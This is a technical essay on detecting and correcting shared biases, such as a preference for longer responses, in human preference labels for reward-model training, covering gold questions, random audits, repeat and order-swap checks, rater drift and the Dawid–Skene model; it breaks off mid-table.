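A common rule of thumb sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. A rater who gives 400 labels would answer about 20. The rule comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, who studied numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, each worker's estimate equals the true value plus a personal bias plus noise. The buyer measures the bias on k questions with known answers and subtracts it from the worker's other estimates. The expected squared error of the final average is then

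(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the number of workers who estimate each item. Raising k measures the biases better and shrinks 1/k. But each worker answers a fixed number of questions, ℓ, so it also leaves fewer answers for the items of interest and lowers r. The best compromise is k ≈ √ℓ. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number is larger by a factor of about 1.7.

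Buyers have since applied the rule well beyond the setting where it was derived. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions for preference labels. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that a few gold questions in a large batch aren't worth having.

Adding questions with known answers helps less than textbook statistics would suggest, because raters adjust their effort to the test. With many questions, a diligent rater is almost certain to get the bonus and can ease off until passing is no longer assured. If effort were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that if the buyer still wants full effort, the variance can shrink only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of only 2.4.

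Gold questions can detect a bias that all the workers share. If every worker in the pricing study overestimated prices by a tenth, the questions with known prices would reveal it, because the buyer records the direction of each error. For preference labels, the buyer usually records only whether each answer is right or wrong. A bias towards length produces extra right answers on aligned pairs and extra wrong answers on conflict pairs, and a single accuracy score combines the two.

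### Leaked and shared answers

Good gold questions are expensive, so buyers tend to reuse them. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that when the pool is small, workers see the same questions again and point them out to one another. Workers who know the gold questions can answer those carefully and rush the rest, which raises their scores on the gold questions while their other labels get worse.

Gold questions are easier to replace if a program generates them. Buyers can check for leaks by adding a few new questions of the same difficulty. If raters do much better on the old questions than on the new ones, they have probably been sharing answers or have at least learned to recognise the old questions. Leaks remove any chance the buyer had of seeing a bias towards length, although they don't create that bias.

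### Clear-cut questions hide the bias

The table shows how accurately raters in the running example answer clear-cut gold questions (q = 4) and questions as hard as their ordinary work (q = 1). Half of each set are conflict pairs.

| Questions | Raters | Aligned | Conflict | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | No bias | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Clear-cut | β = 1.5 | over 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Ordinary | No bias | 73% | 73% | 73% |
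| Ordinary | β = 1.5 | 92% | 38% | 65% |

On clear-cut questions, the biased raters score 96% and the unbiased ones 98%, so both would pass any reasonable test. A biased rater passes the 20-question test above more than 99.9% of the time. The bias is the same size in every row, but a far better response wins even when it is shorter. On ordinary pairs, where the responses are closer in quality, the bias changes many choices.

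The problem can be worse when a reward model picks the questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues run a trained reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those with predicted probabilities furthest from 50%. In the running example, a reward model trained on the biased labels would predict that the longer response wins 92% of the time on ordinary aligned pairs and 62% of the time on ordinary conflict pairs, so this method would select the aligned pairs first. A conflict pair would need a quality gap of 4 for its prediction to be as far from 50% as that of an aligned pair with a gap of 1.

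On a test of ordinary aligned pairs, the biased raters would score 92% and the unbiased ones 73%, so a buyer who paid bonuses based on these scores would be rewarding the bias.

Liu, Cai and colleagues sensibly suggest that experts filter the reward model's selection, but filtering wouldn't add the conflict pairs that the test lacks. The answers to the aligned pairs are all correct, so an expert would have no reason to remove them. The researchers also found that, in most of six public datasets, their reward model matched over 90% of the human labels on the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They read this as evidence that the model recovers the true preferences, but a reward model with the same bias as the raters would match their labels just as well.

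Their theory does not allow for shared bias either. It gives each annotator a level of commitment and assumes that a fully committed annotator chooses according to the ideal probabilities, so it cannot represent a diligent rater with a strong bias towards length.

### When the answer key has the same bias

Entry tests for preference work often use labels from the buyer's own staff as the answer key. The best-documented case is several years old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes four criteria for selecting contractors to work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The first two were how often candidates agreed with the researchers' labels when flagging sensitive text and when ranking model outputs. The third was the researchers' grades for candidates' responses to delicate prompts, and the fourth was which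 topics or cultural groups candidates said they felt able to judge. The final choice was subjective, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement for flagging and for ranking. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, reports that the team ended up with about 40 contractors. The survey found no further information about hiring for GPT-4 and later work.

Meta used similar tests for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one with 31 questions, in which candidates graded and ranked answers. Those who agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26 questions passed.

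Testing candidate raters against the research team's own answers makes sense if the target is whatever the team prefers. It also shows whether a candidate has understood the instructions. But if the target is what a well-informed user would find accurate and useful, the researchers are another panel of raters and may share the raters' bias.

Suppose the research team in the running example also has a length bias of 1.5 and settles each answer by a large vote. On ordinary pairs, the longer response wins that vote every time, including on conflict pairs. Candidates with the same bias would match the resulting answer key on 77% of questions, while unbiased candidates would match it on 50%, the same rate as random clicking. With 40 questions and a 75% pass mark, about 72% of the biased candidates would pass, but fewer than one in a thousand of the unbiased ones would. Even if half the candidates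 were unbiased, almost everyone hired would have the length bias.

Real researchers probably don't favor length this strongly, and OpenAI did not select on rankings alone. Still, the calculation shows that a demanding test with a flawed answer key can be worse than no test, and that harder questions don't help unless the answers come from a better source.

Comparing raters with researchers during the work has the same weakness. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI summarisation study mentioned earlier, defined a labeller's accuracy as agreement with the researchers' preferences. In the main evaluations, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. That is good evidence that the labellers had learned to judge roughly as the researchers did, but the same cue could have swayed both groups. Even so, *How Humans Help LLMs*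 (2025) describes monitoring by experts as the industry's usual form of quality control.

### Gold questions of ordinary difficulty

A buyer can make gold questions sensitive to a shared bias by changing which pairs go in and how the answers are scored.

1. Write down the target and the cue of interest before choosing any questions.
2. Draw candidate pairs from the ordinary work, so that they match it in topic, format and difficulty.
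3. Settle each answer with an independent standard, such as a factual source, without looking at the raters' labels or at a reward model trained on them.
4. Sort the pairs into aligned and conflict pairs, and keep equal numbers of each with similar gaps in quality.
5. Mix them into the work without giving feedback, and compare the whole pool's accuracy on the two halves.

In the running example, the biased pool answers correctly on 92% of aligned pairs but only 38% of conflict pairs. This gap reveals the bias, and the two rates also give its size. The log-odds of a correct answer are q + β on aligned pairs and q − β on conflict pairs, here 2.5 and −0.5. Half their difference gives β = 1.5, and half their sum gives q = 1.

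Gold questions should have certain answers, but they can still be hard. If a response gives a wrong date in its fourth paragraph, many raters will overlook it, even though anyone with a reliable source can prove the error.

An accuracy gap between the halves can have other causes. If the conflict pairs had a quality gap of only 0.5, unbiased raters would score 62% on them and 73% on the aligned pairs. The buyer should therefore match the halves for difficulty, perhaps by the number and seriousness of the errors in the worse response. Difficulty alone can't bring accuracy below 50%, so when a pool scores 38% on conflict pairs, something is drawing the raters towards the worse response. The cause may be length or something that tends to accompany it, such as a confident tone or more headings. Separating these requires edited pairs that differ only in the cue being tested.

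The buyer shouldn't use these harder questions to dismiss individual raters, because even an unbiased rater gets 27% of them wrong and would usually fail a test with an 80% pass mark. Clear-cut gold questions are still better for finding careless raters. The harder questions are for measuring the pool as a whole, and the buyer can divide them among many raters, giving each only a few.

Step 5 rules out feedback because raters learn from it. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the choice of training examples biased workers, and that workers did best when the training questions were spread evenly over the possible answers. By the same reasoning, visible gold made up mostly of aligned pairs would teach raters that the longer response is usually right, so the quality check would itself introduce a shared bias.

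Known answers can also go out of date when the labelling instructions change. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting InstructGPT's training labels, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a gold question's correct answer was a helpful response with a small falsehood during training, that answer could be wrong by the final evaluations.

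### Auditing a random sample

Gold questions test only for the cues that the buyer thought of, but a random audit can also catch errors caused by other cues. The buyer draws a sample from all the labelled pairs, has each one judged against an independent standard, and counts how often the raters' labels were wrong. Because the sample is random, its error rate estimates the error rate in the whole dataset. In the running example, an audit of 400 pairs would put the biased pool's error rate at about 35%, give or take five percentage points.

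The auditor can't detect a bias from that figure alone, since the unbiased pool has an error rate of 27%, and also needs to check which responses the errors favour. In the biased pool, 89% of the wrong labels favour the longer response, compared with half in the unbiased pool. If longer responses were usually better in this dataset, even unbiased raters' errors would mostly favour the shorter one, so comparing error rates on aligned and conflict pairs is safer. The buyer can repeat the comparison for formatting, tone or any other feature, although testing many features will turn up some differences by chance.

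The audit is only as good as its standard:

- For factual questions, somebody has to check each claim against a reliable source. This settles which response is more accurate but not which is more useful.
- For code, the auditor can run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right output. They need to cover the cases that matter, and they don't measure whether the code is readable.
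- For open-ended work, experts can study both responses for much longer than raters do, with access to sources and without seeing the raters' choices. More time helps with errors that raters missed through haste. It may do nothing about a taste that the experts share with them.

Auditors must also try to determine the correct answer for every pair in the sample. If they drop the difficult ones, clear-cut pairs will be overrepresented, and the estimate will be too optimistic for the same reason that estimates from ordinary gold questions are.

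### Assertive wording and factual errors

An experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) shows how an outside check can expose an error that the usual quality controls miss. Crowdworkers first examined 900 responses to requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some marked specific errors, and others gave an overall score. All were native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on earlier tasks.

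The workers did well on both an attention check and a measure of agreement. For the attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a response with one written for a different prompt, and workers correctly rated the misplaced response lower over 97% of the time. Agreement between workers was measured with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, and ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals.

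In the attention check, workers marked responses as less factual when they were placed under the wrong prompt. The misplacement made the responses irrelevant but didn't change whether their facts were true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed an overall impression and let it influence their judgment of each kind of error.

In a second experiment with 1,500 responses, the researchers used hidden instructions to tell the models to respond cautiously and uncertainly, authoritatively and persuasively, or in simpler or more complex language. They then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared the results with the crowd's. The table gives the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

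| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers reported the most factual errors in the more assertive responses, where crowd workers reported the fewest. The crowd workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers in the less assertive responses, but less than a tenth as many in the more assertive ones. They had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

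Some of the shortfall may come from how the annotations were combined rather than from bias. In the first experiment, the researchers took the most common answer among four annotations per response, and they used a similar set-up in the second. The combined answer would therefore miss an error that only one worker in four noticed. But that would not by itself explain why the shortfall grew with assertiveness, which is what a shared bias predicts.

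One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers who judged the errors were testing their own hypothesis, and they say that their ratings are "not strictly" unbiased. If they divided the 300 examples evenly among the five styles, each percentage rests on about 60 responses. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance, although the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is hard to explain that way. The workers were also marking errors, not choosing between responses. But their overall quality scores rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, and factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such judgments could therefore learn to favour confident mistakes.

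### Correcting the labels with an audit

An audit can do more than measure the damage. Suppose the biased raters chose the longer response in 77% of all pairs. In the audited sample they chose it in 76%, while the independent standard favoured it in 50%. The raters' figure is therefore about 26 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the whole dataset is 77 − 26 = 51%. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones:

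corrected average = cheap average on all pairs + (trusted average − cheap average on the audited pairs).

The correction removes the bias on average, whatever its cause, so nobody has to identify the cue behind it. Its precision depends on the size of the audit and on how closely the cheap labels follow the trusted ones.

Developers can apply the same correction to each step of training a reward model. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that removing all the bias can cost too much when trusted labels are scarce, because the corrected updates become very noisy. Their method gives the trusted labels a weight a, which leaves a share 1 − a of the bias in the update. With unlimited cheap labels, the weight that minimises the total error is

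a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted labels in each update, and S is the part of their variance that the cheap labels cannot explain. A large bias or plenty of trusted labels pushes a towards 1. When B² equals S/n, a is one half, and half of the bias stays in.

The researchers tested ABC-Align on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the human labels for 5% of the training pairs and used weaker reward models to label the rest. A reward model trained only on the human labels reached 66% accuracy on held-out human preferences. When the AI labeller agreed with people on 74% of pairs, pooling the human and AI labels raised accuracy to 68%, an earlier method that removes all the bias raised it to 71%, and ABC-Align raised it to 78%. With a labeller that agreed with people on 66% of pairs, pooling lowered accuracy to 64%, while ABC-Align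 raised it to 73%.

ABC-Align scored 71% even when the AI labels came from an untrained model that agreed with people half the time. That was five points more than training on the human labels alone. The untrained model's labels should contain no useful information about preferences, so some of the method's advantage must come from something else, perhaps steadier training.

For a buyer worried about shared human bias, the choice of trusted labels matters more than the choice of method. In these tests, both the trusted labels and the labels used to measure success were human preferences. If people share a bias towards length, the correction will move the reward model closer to that bias. Frankel and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test on school mathematics, where they could check the answers. ABC-Align again did best, with 72% of held-out problems solved when 5% of the training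 prompts had verified answers and 75% when 30% did. A buyer could use audited preference pairs as the trusted labels in the same way. If the aim is to remove a known bias, though, it would be safer to fix a at 1 and pay for a larger audit than to let the method leave some of the bias in.

### Where no independent standard exists

Many preference questions have no answer that annotators could look up, such as whether a condolence message is too formal or how bluntly a model should criticise a business plan. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that language tasks, unlike images of cats and dogs, usually have no clearly correct label, which makes it hard to tell an unusual preference from a lack of effort.

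A buyer could audit the part of the work that can be checked and assume that the bias is the same in the rest. This is reasonable for a cue like the order of the responses, which has nothing to do with quality. It is risky for length, because raters who overvalue long answers to factual questions may be right to prefer a longer reply to someone in distress.

The alternative is to define the target as the judgment of particular people under particular conditions. For advice, it might be what users think a week later, after trying it. Hosking and colleagues similarly propose measuring how useful responses are in real conditions. The buyer can then audit a random sample against those later judgments. This will be slow and expensive, and users may never notice that the advice was wrong. For questions of values, someone must first decide whose judgment counts, and experts in ethics have no answer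 key.

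## Repeating, reordering and rewording comparisons

Without an answer key, a buyer can still test whether a rater's choice stays the same after a change that should not affect it. The buyer can show the rater the same pair again later, reverse the order of the two responses, or reword them without changing their content. The buyer can also track a rater's labels over a session or several months. Each check detects the influence of whatever changes between the two judgments. A steady preference for longer responses affects both judgments equally, so these checks miss it.

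### The same pair, shown again

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session and otherwise after at least 20 other items. The buyer should pick the repeats at random and hide the earlier answers. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify only very erratic raters. With 20 repeats, a rater who makes the same choice 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. The average over a large pool of raters is much more precise.

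Raters rarely give all the same labels when they repeat a task. In an experiment reported in *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four language tasks and labelled them again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier labels 74% of the time and one another's 67% of the time. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so both figures are probably lower than for ordinary work. If we take the figures at face value, people's changes of mind would account for about three quarters of the disagreement between them.

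Preference labels seem to be no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions. When they repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response in 51 (68%). They kept 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) but only 17 of 29 slight ones (59%). The researchers then used only strong preferences, although the difference could be due to chance in so small a sample.

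Even an attentive rater will switch between two nearly equal responses, so low consistency doesn't have to mean careless work. High consistency doesn't prove good work either. Raters in the running example choose afresh each time, so they agree with themselves exactly as often as with one another. A stronger length bias makes them more consistent but less accurate. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", as in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, would also look reliable.

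*Consistency is Key* proposes interpreting raters' agreement with themselves alongside their agreement with one another. If only the first is high, the task is probably subjective. If both are low, the task is ambiguous or the work is poor. If both are high, the scheme labels the task straightforward and the quality good, but a strong bias shared by the raters would also make both high. The scheme also failed the paper's own test, in which two researchers sorted the texts into straightforward, subjective and ambiguous ones. They often disagreed, and the categories did not explain the agreement rates.

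Discarding the pairs on which a rater changed their mind strengthens a shared bias, just like discarding the pairs on which two raters disagree.

### Swapping the two responses

Position bias is a tendency to choose whichever response appears in a particular place. To measure it, the buyer randomizes which response comes first in each comparison and records the order. If position has no influence, the first response wins about half the time, regardless of quality. The check works even when every rater favors the first response, because that response then wins more than half the time.

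The position test works because the buyer controls which response comes first. If the order is drawn at random, the better response won't systematically come first, and being first has no value under any sensible target. Length is harder to test because the language model that wrote the responses determined how long they were, and longer ones may really be better. Swapping the order doesn't change the length of either response. Edited pairs, discussed later, give the buyer similar control over length.

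The table adds a position bias of 0.5 to the unbiased raters from the running example. They now pick the better response with probability σ(1.5) when it comes first and σ(0.5) when it comes second.

| | No position bias | Position bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First response wins | 50% | 60% |
| Correct labels | 73% | 72% |
| Same choice when repeated in the same order | 61% | 62% |
| Same choice when repeated in swapped order | 61% | 58% |

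Counting how often the first response wins is the more sensitive test and needs no repeats. The swapped repeats show the bias only through the small gap between 62% and 58%, and a buyer without same-order repeats for comparison could easily mistake the changes for ordinary indecision.

A design that changes both time and order is still useful when the answers barely change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale, so neither the delay nor the reversal had much effect. Ratings from two different annotators were that close only 78–84% of the time.

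People often show little position bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options flipped. Both the human raters and the AI judge gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. In data analysed for *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. All three AI judges chose it more than half the time, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time.

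The test depends on showing the responses in random order. Human raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second response by about five percentage points, but the researchers could not tell whether position was the cause, because stronger models might have written more of the second responses. Random order also makes position bias less harmful to the reward model, because the bias then adds noise to the training data without favouring one kind of response. If one model's answers always came second, a bias towards second responses would favour that model.

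### Finding the raters with a position bias

A pool can pass the overall count if half its raters lean left and half lean right. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, describe a way to find the individuals. They model the strength of a rater's preference for item i on the left over item j on the right as

θ(i) − θ(j) + γ + noise,

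where the θs are scores common to all raters and γ is that rater's own lean towards the left. They assume that γ is zero for most raters.

With hundreds of raters, some will lean to one side by chance, so the method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the raters it flags. It pairs each rater's γ with a decoy, a variable with similar statistical properties but no real connection to the answers. The fitting procedure adds variables to the model one by one, starting with those that explain the most. A γ that enters well before its decoy is probably real. The number of decoys that enter before their originals indicates how many γs entered by chance, so the researchers can set a cutoff that keeps the false discovery rate near a chosen level, here 10%.

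In simulations with 150 raters, 50 of them biased, the method found at least 48 of the 50 on average, and about 10–13% of the raters it flagged were unbiased. In a dataset of 14,011 judgments of which of two people looked older, it flagged 17 of 94 raters. Some of the 17 had chosen the same side every time, while others had only chosen one side more often than the other.

A simple count of left and right choices would distinguish between raters less well. In a comparison of how hard texts were to read, two raters each chose the left text all six times. The method flagged the one who matched the overall ranking on three of the six pairs and cleared the one who matched it on five. Since that ranking comes from the raters themselves, any length bias they share could affect which raters the method flags.

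In another dataset, Xu and colleagues examined judgments of one image and its distorted versions. All 20 flagged raters favored the left option, and 13 chose it every time. The interface selected the left button by default, and lazy raters apparently accepted it.

### The same content in other words

To test wording, the buyer writes two versions of an item or question and randomly assigns raters to one of them. A third group should see the original wording again, to show how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants rated 30 items with the original wording, and another 30 participants rated the same items with slightly different wording. Their average ratings correlated with the original ratings at 0.98 and 0.97, so the new wording made almost no difference. A correlation would miss a change that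 raised every rating by ten points, but the researchers also compared the distributions of ratings and found no significant difference.

A wording test can expose a shared bias if the wording causes it. If the word "thorough" in the instructions draws every rater towards longer responses and "useful" does not, raters given "thorough" will choose longer responses more often. The test will miss a bias that raters have under both wordings. The two versions must also ask for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete", which adds a criterion, so a difference in the answers would not indicate bias.

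### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and some people scored the same exchange more than once. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, without repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of identical or similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

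They found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Neither figure measures how often people change their minds. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater had scored two different texts and might have had good reason to score them differently. The appendix also reports a rate of 55% among nearly 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

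The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful. Their classification implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were cases in which a rater scored the more harmful prompt clearly higher, as expected. The other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, are a better test:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
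|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Many people gave very different scores on the app prompts, but the differences cancelled out and the average hardly moved. The average fell by 15 points on the reactor prompts, so the change in wording pushed the pool in one direction. Adding more raters would not remove that kind of effect. This result depends on the prompts being equivalent, which was one researcher's judgment, and a reader could reasonably find the first reactor request more dangerous.

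Ghafouri and colleagues applied a stricter test of repetition by narrowing the PRISM cases to those with the same prompt, response and model. In the 44 cases that remained, scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 cases reflected no real opinion, 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot, 4 came from confusion about the task, and 1 reflected a real but unsettled view. They had selected all 44 because the scores differed, so these numbers don't measure how common such changes are. They also based the categories on their own view of what people could plausibly have opinions about, not on what the raters were thinking.

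### Consistent raters are not necessarily right

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency was related to how harmful people considered the prompts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater:

variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random.

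Raters with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. The correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Removing the high-ratio raters would therefore raise the average harm rating as well as reduce its noise. Buyers could not easily have screened these raters out in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

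Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of more valid preferences. Their results show that inconsistency, measured this way, is associated with a systematic difference in harm ratings, but not that the stricter raters are right. Nobody had established the correct harm ratings, so the 13-point gap could equally reflect one group being too strict or the other too lenient.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency, because it uses only one rating of each prompt. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater may reasonably give very different scores within one theme. A rater who reacts only to the topic, giving 90 to everything about self-harm and 10 to everything about company records, would look more consistent. The rating scale may also produce part of the correlation, since a strict rater's scores for the more harmful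 themes bunch near 100 and can't vary much.

The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of the verdicts. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped when only low-ratio raters remained, and 11 when only high-ratio raters did. Seventeen is 11% of 150, so the 18.6% appears to add the flips from two opposite filters. Many of the prompts were borderline by design, and removing a random half of the raters would probably flip some verdicts too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

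### Changes over a session or over months

To look for drift, the buyer records when each rater gave each label and plots, for example, how often the rater chose the longer response early and late in a session. The items should come in random order so that a change in the labels doesn't just reflect a change in the items.

Attention checks can miss this kind of change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an image annotator who passed eight of ten attention checks and was almost perfect for most of a 200-image session, but became less accurate in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers chose this annotator to illustrate drift, so the case doesn't show how common it is.

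Repetitive answers can be another sign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9 over seven batches. The increase was clear for two of the three annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in the same batches. When preference data presents the two responses in random order, runs of "first" or "second" should average about two labels. Much longer runs suggest that the rater has stopped reading.

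Hidden repeats can show whether a rater's standard has changed. Two annotators for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) marked annoying phrasing in research papers and unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which shows no sign of drift. The other changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. That annotator's share of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers also rose from 5.6% to 10% between two batches labelled on different days. But two changed labels are far too few for McNemar's test, the usual test for direction, which counts only changed labels and needs at least six to reach the 5% level, even if all the changes go the same way.

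Drift over months can come from staff changes. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) reports that people who joined an annotation project later passed fewer quality checks and took longer, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. A buyer should therefore track the same raters over time as well as the pool's average.

Monitoring based on agreement can miss a change that affects all raters at once. *Minority Reports* (2025) includes hourly charts of how often each image annotator disagreed with the majority. These can reveal one person whose work is getting worse, but if everyone changes together, the majority changes too. Suppose the length bias in the running example rises from 1 to 2 during a work shift. Accuracy falls from 69% to 61%, but agreement between two raters rises from 65% to 76%, so the work would appear to be improving on the chart. The share of labels favouring the longer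 response rises from 69% to 84%, which would reveal the change. To rule out a change in the responses themselves as the cause, the buyer can include the same set of comparisons in every batch and give them to raters who haven't seen them before.

### Could stress or fatigue shift raters together?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged strain may cause such shared shifts, which could reach the reward model as described earlier. They expect strained raters to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. This preference should grow with exposure to distressing material and be strongest on prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss, with little change on neutral questions.

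The strain could come from preference work itself or carry over from other jobs, such as content moderation. If it comes from preference work, labels should drift within a session as the recent share of distressing prompts rises. If it carries over, labels should depend on what the rater did before. In both cases, raters who share working conditions may shift at the same time, for example after a policy change or a surge of distressing material. A simultaneous shift alone is weak evidence of strain, because new instructions would produce one even among well-rested raters.

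Testing the hypothesis requires rater identities, timestamps, prompt topics and a record of changes to the instructions and to the models that wrote the responses. Work schedules, breaks and earlier assignments would help separate strain from other causes. Outside researchers rarely have access to these records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable after allowing for topic, model version and instructions, or if the same raters' labels did not drift within sessions.

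They report no measurements from preference raters. The pilot study they propose would examine the outputs of three versions of an open model. This could test their measures of emotional language, but not what caused that language. More direct evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned raters to different workloads or rest breaks and had them all judge the same pairs.

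## Estimating rater accuracy from the labels alone

A buyer with no answer key can have several raters judge each pair, then use a statistical model to estimate the right answers and each rater's accuracy together. Such models are more accurate than a majority vote when some raters are careless and others are good. But they depend on an assumption about how raters' errors are related, and the labels are often not enough to test it.

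### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knew the patients' true answers. The model has a hidden true label for each item and an error table for each rater, which lists how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. For example, a rater might pick the first response 80% of the time when it is better and 30% when it is worse.

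Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the likely labels. The analyst has neither, so the procedure alternates between them. Toloka, a labelling platform, describes the two alternating steps in its software documentation. With a majority vote as the starting point, the whole procedure is:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
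2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers to fill in the error tables.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first picks response A and the other two pick B. The first rater's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and each of the other votes gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for B. The combined odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, for A. A is therefore better with probability 80%, although a majority vote would choose B.

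Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if raters err independently given the true label, meaning that one rater's mistake on a pair doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely. Under that assumption, raters can agree more often than chance only because they are accurate, so the model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### Confident errors in the running example

The biased raters in the running example violate this assumption. On conflict pairs, where the longer response is worse, a single rater is wrong 62% of the time and the majority vote of five raters is wrong 72%. With 25 raters, the majority would be wrong on about 90% of conflict pairs, and with 101 raters, on over 99%.

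The Dawid–Skene model can't correct this by reweighting the raters, because they all have the same bias and therefore get the same weight. Its answers thus match the majority's, and the probabilities it attaches to them are far too high. If we fit the model to a large set of pairs with five votes each, it estimates that every rater is 80% accurate, when the true figure is 65%.

| Vote | Share of pairs | Model's probability that the majority is right | How often the majority is right |
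|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 39% | 99.9% | 88% |
| 4–1 | 31% | 99% | 55% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 80% | 42% |

When the vote is 3–2, the buyer would do better to side with the minority, because 92% of these votes are on conflict pairs. A buyer who kept only the pairs with a probability above 95% would expect fewer than one wrong label in a hundred but would get 27.

The model can also give the least weight to the best rater. Suppose a panel has two biased raters, who are each right 65% of the time, and one unbiased rater, who is right 73% of the time. Because the biased raters agree with each other more often than with the unbiased rater, the model estimates their accuracy at 81% and the unbiased rater's at 61%. It then gives each biased rater's vote about three times as much weight as the unbiased rater's.

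### Different explanations for the same votes

The table below compares three explanations of how five raters' votes split in the running example. In the second, the raters have no bias, but half the pairs are easy (a quality gap of 2.5) and half are hard (a gap of 0.5).

| Explanation | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 | Accuracy of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
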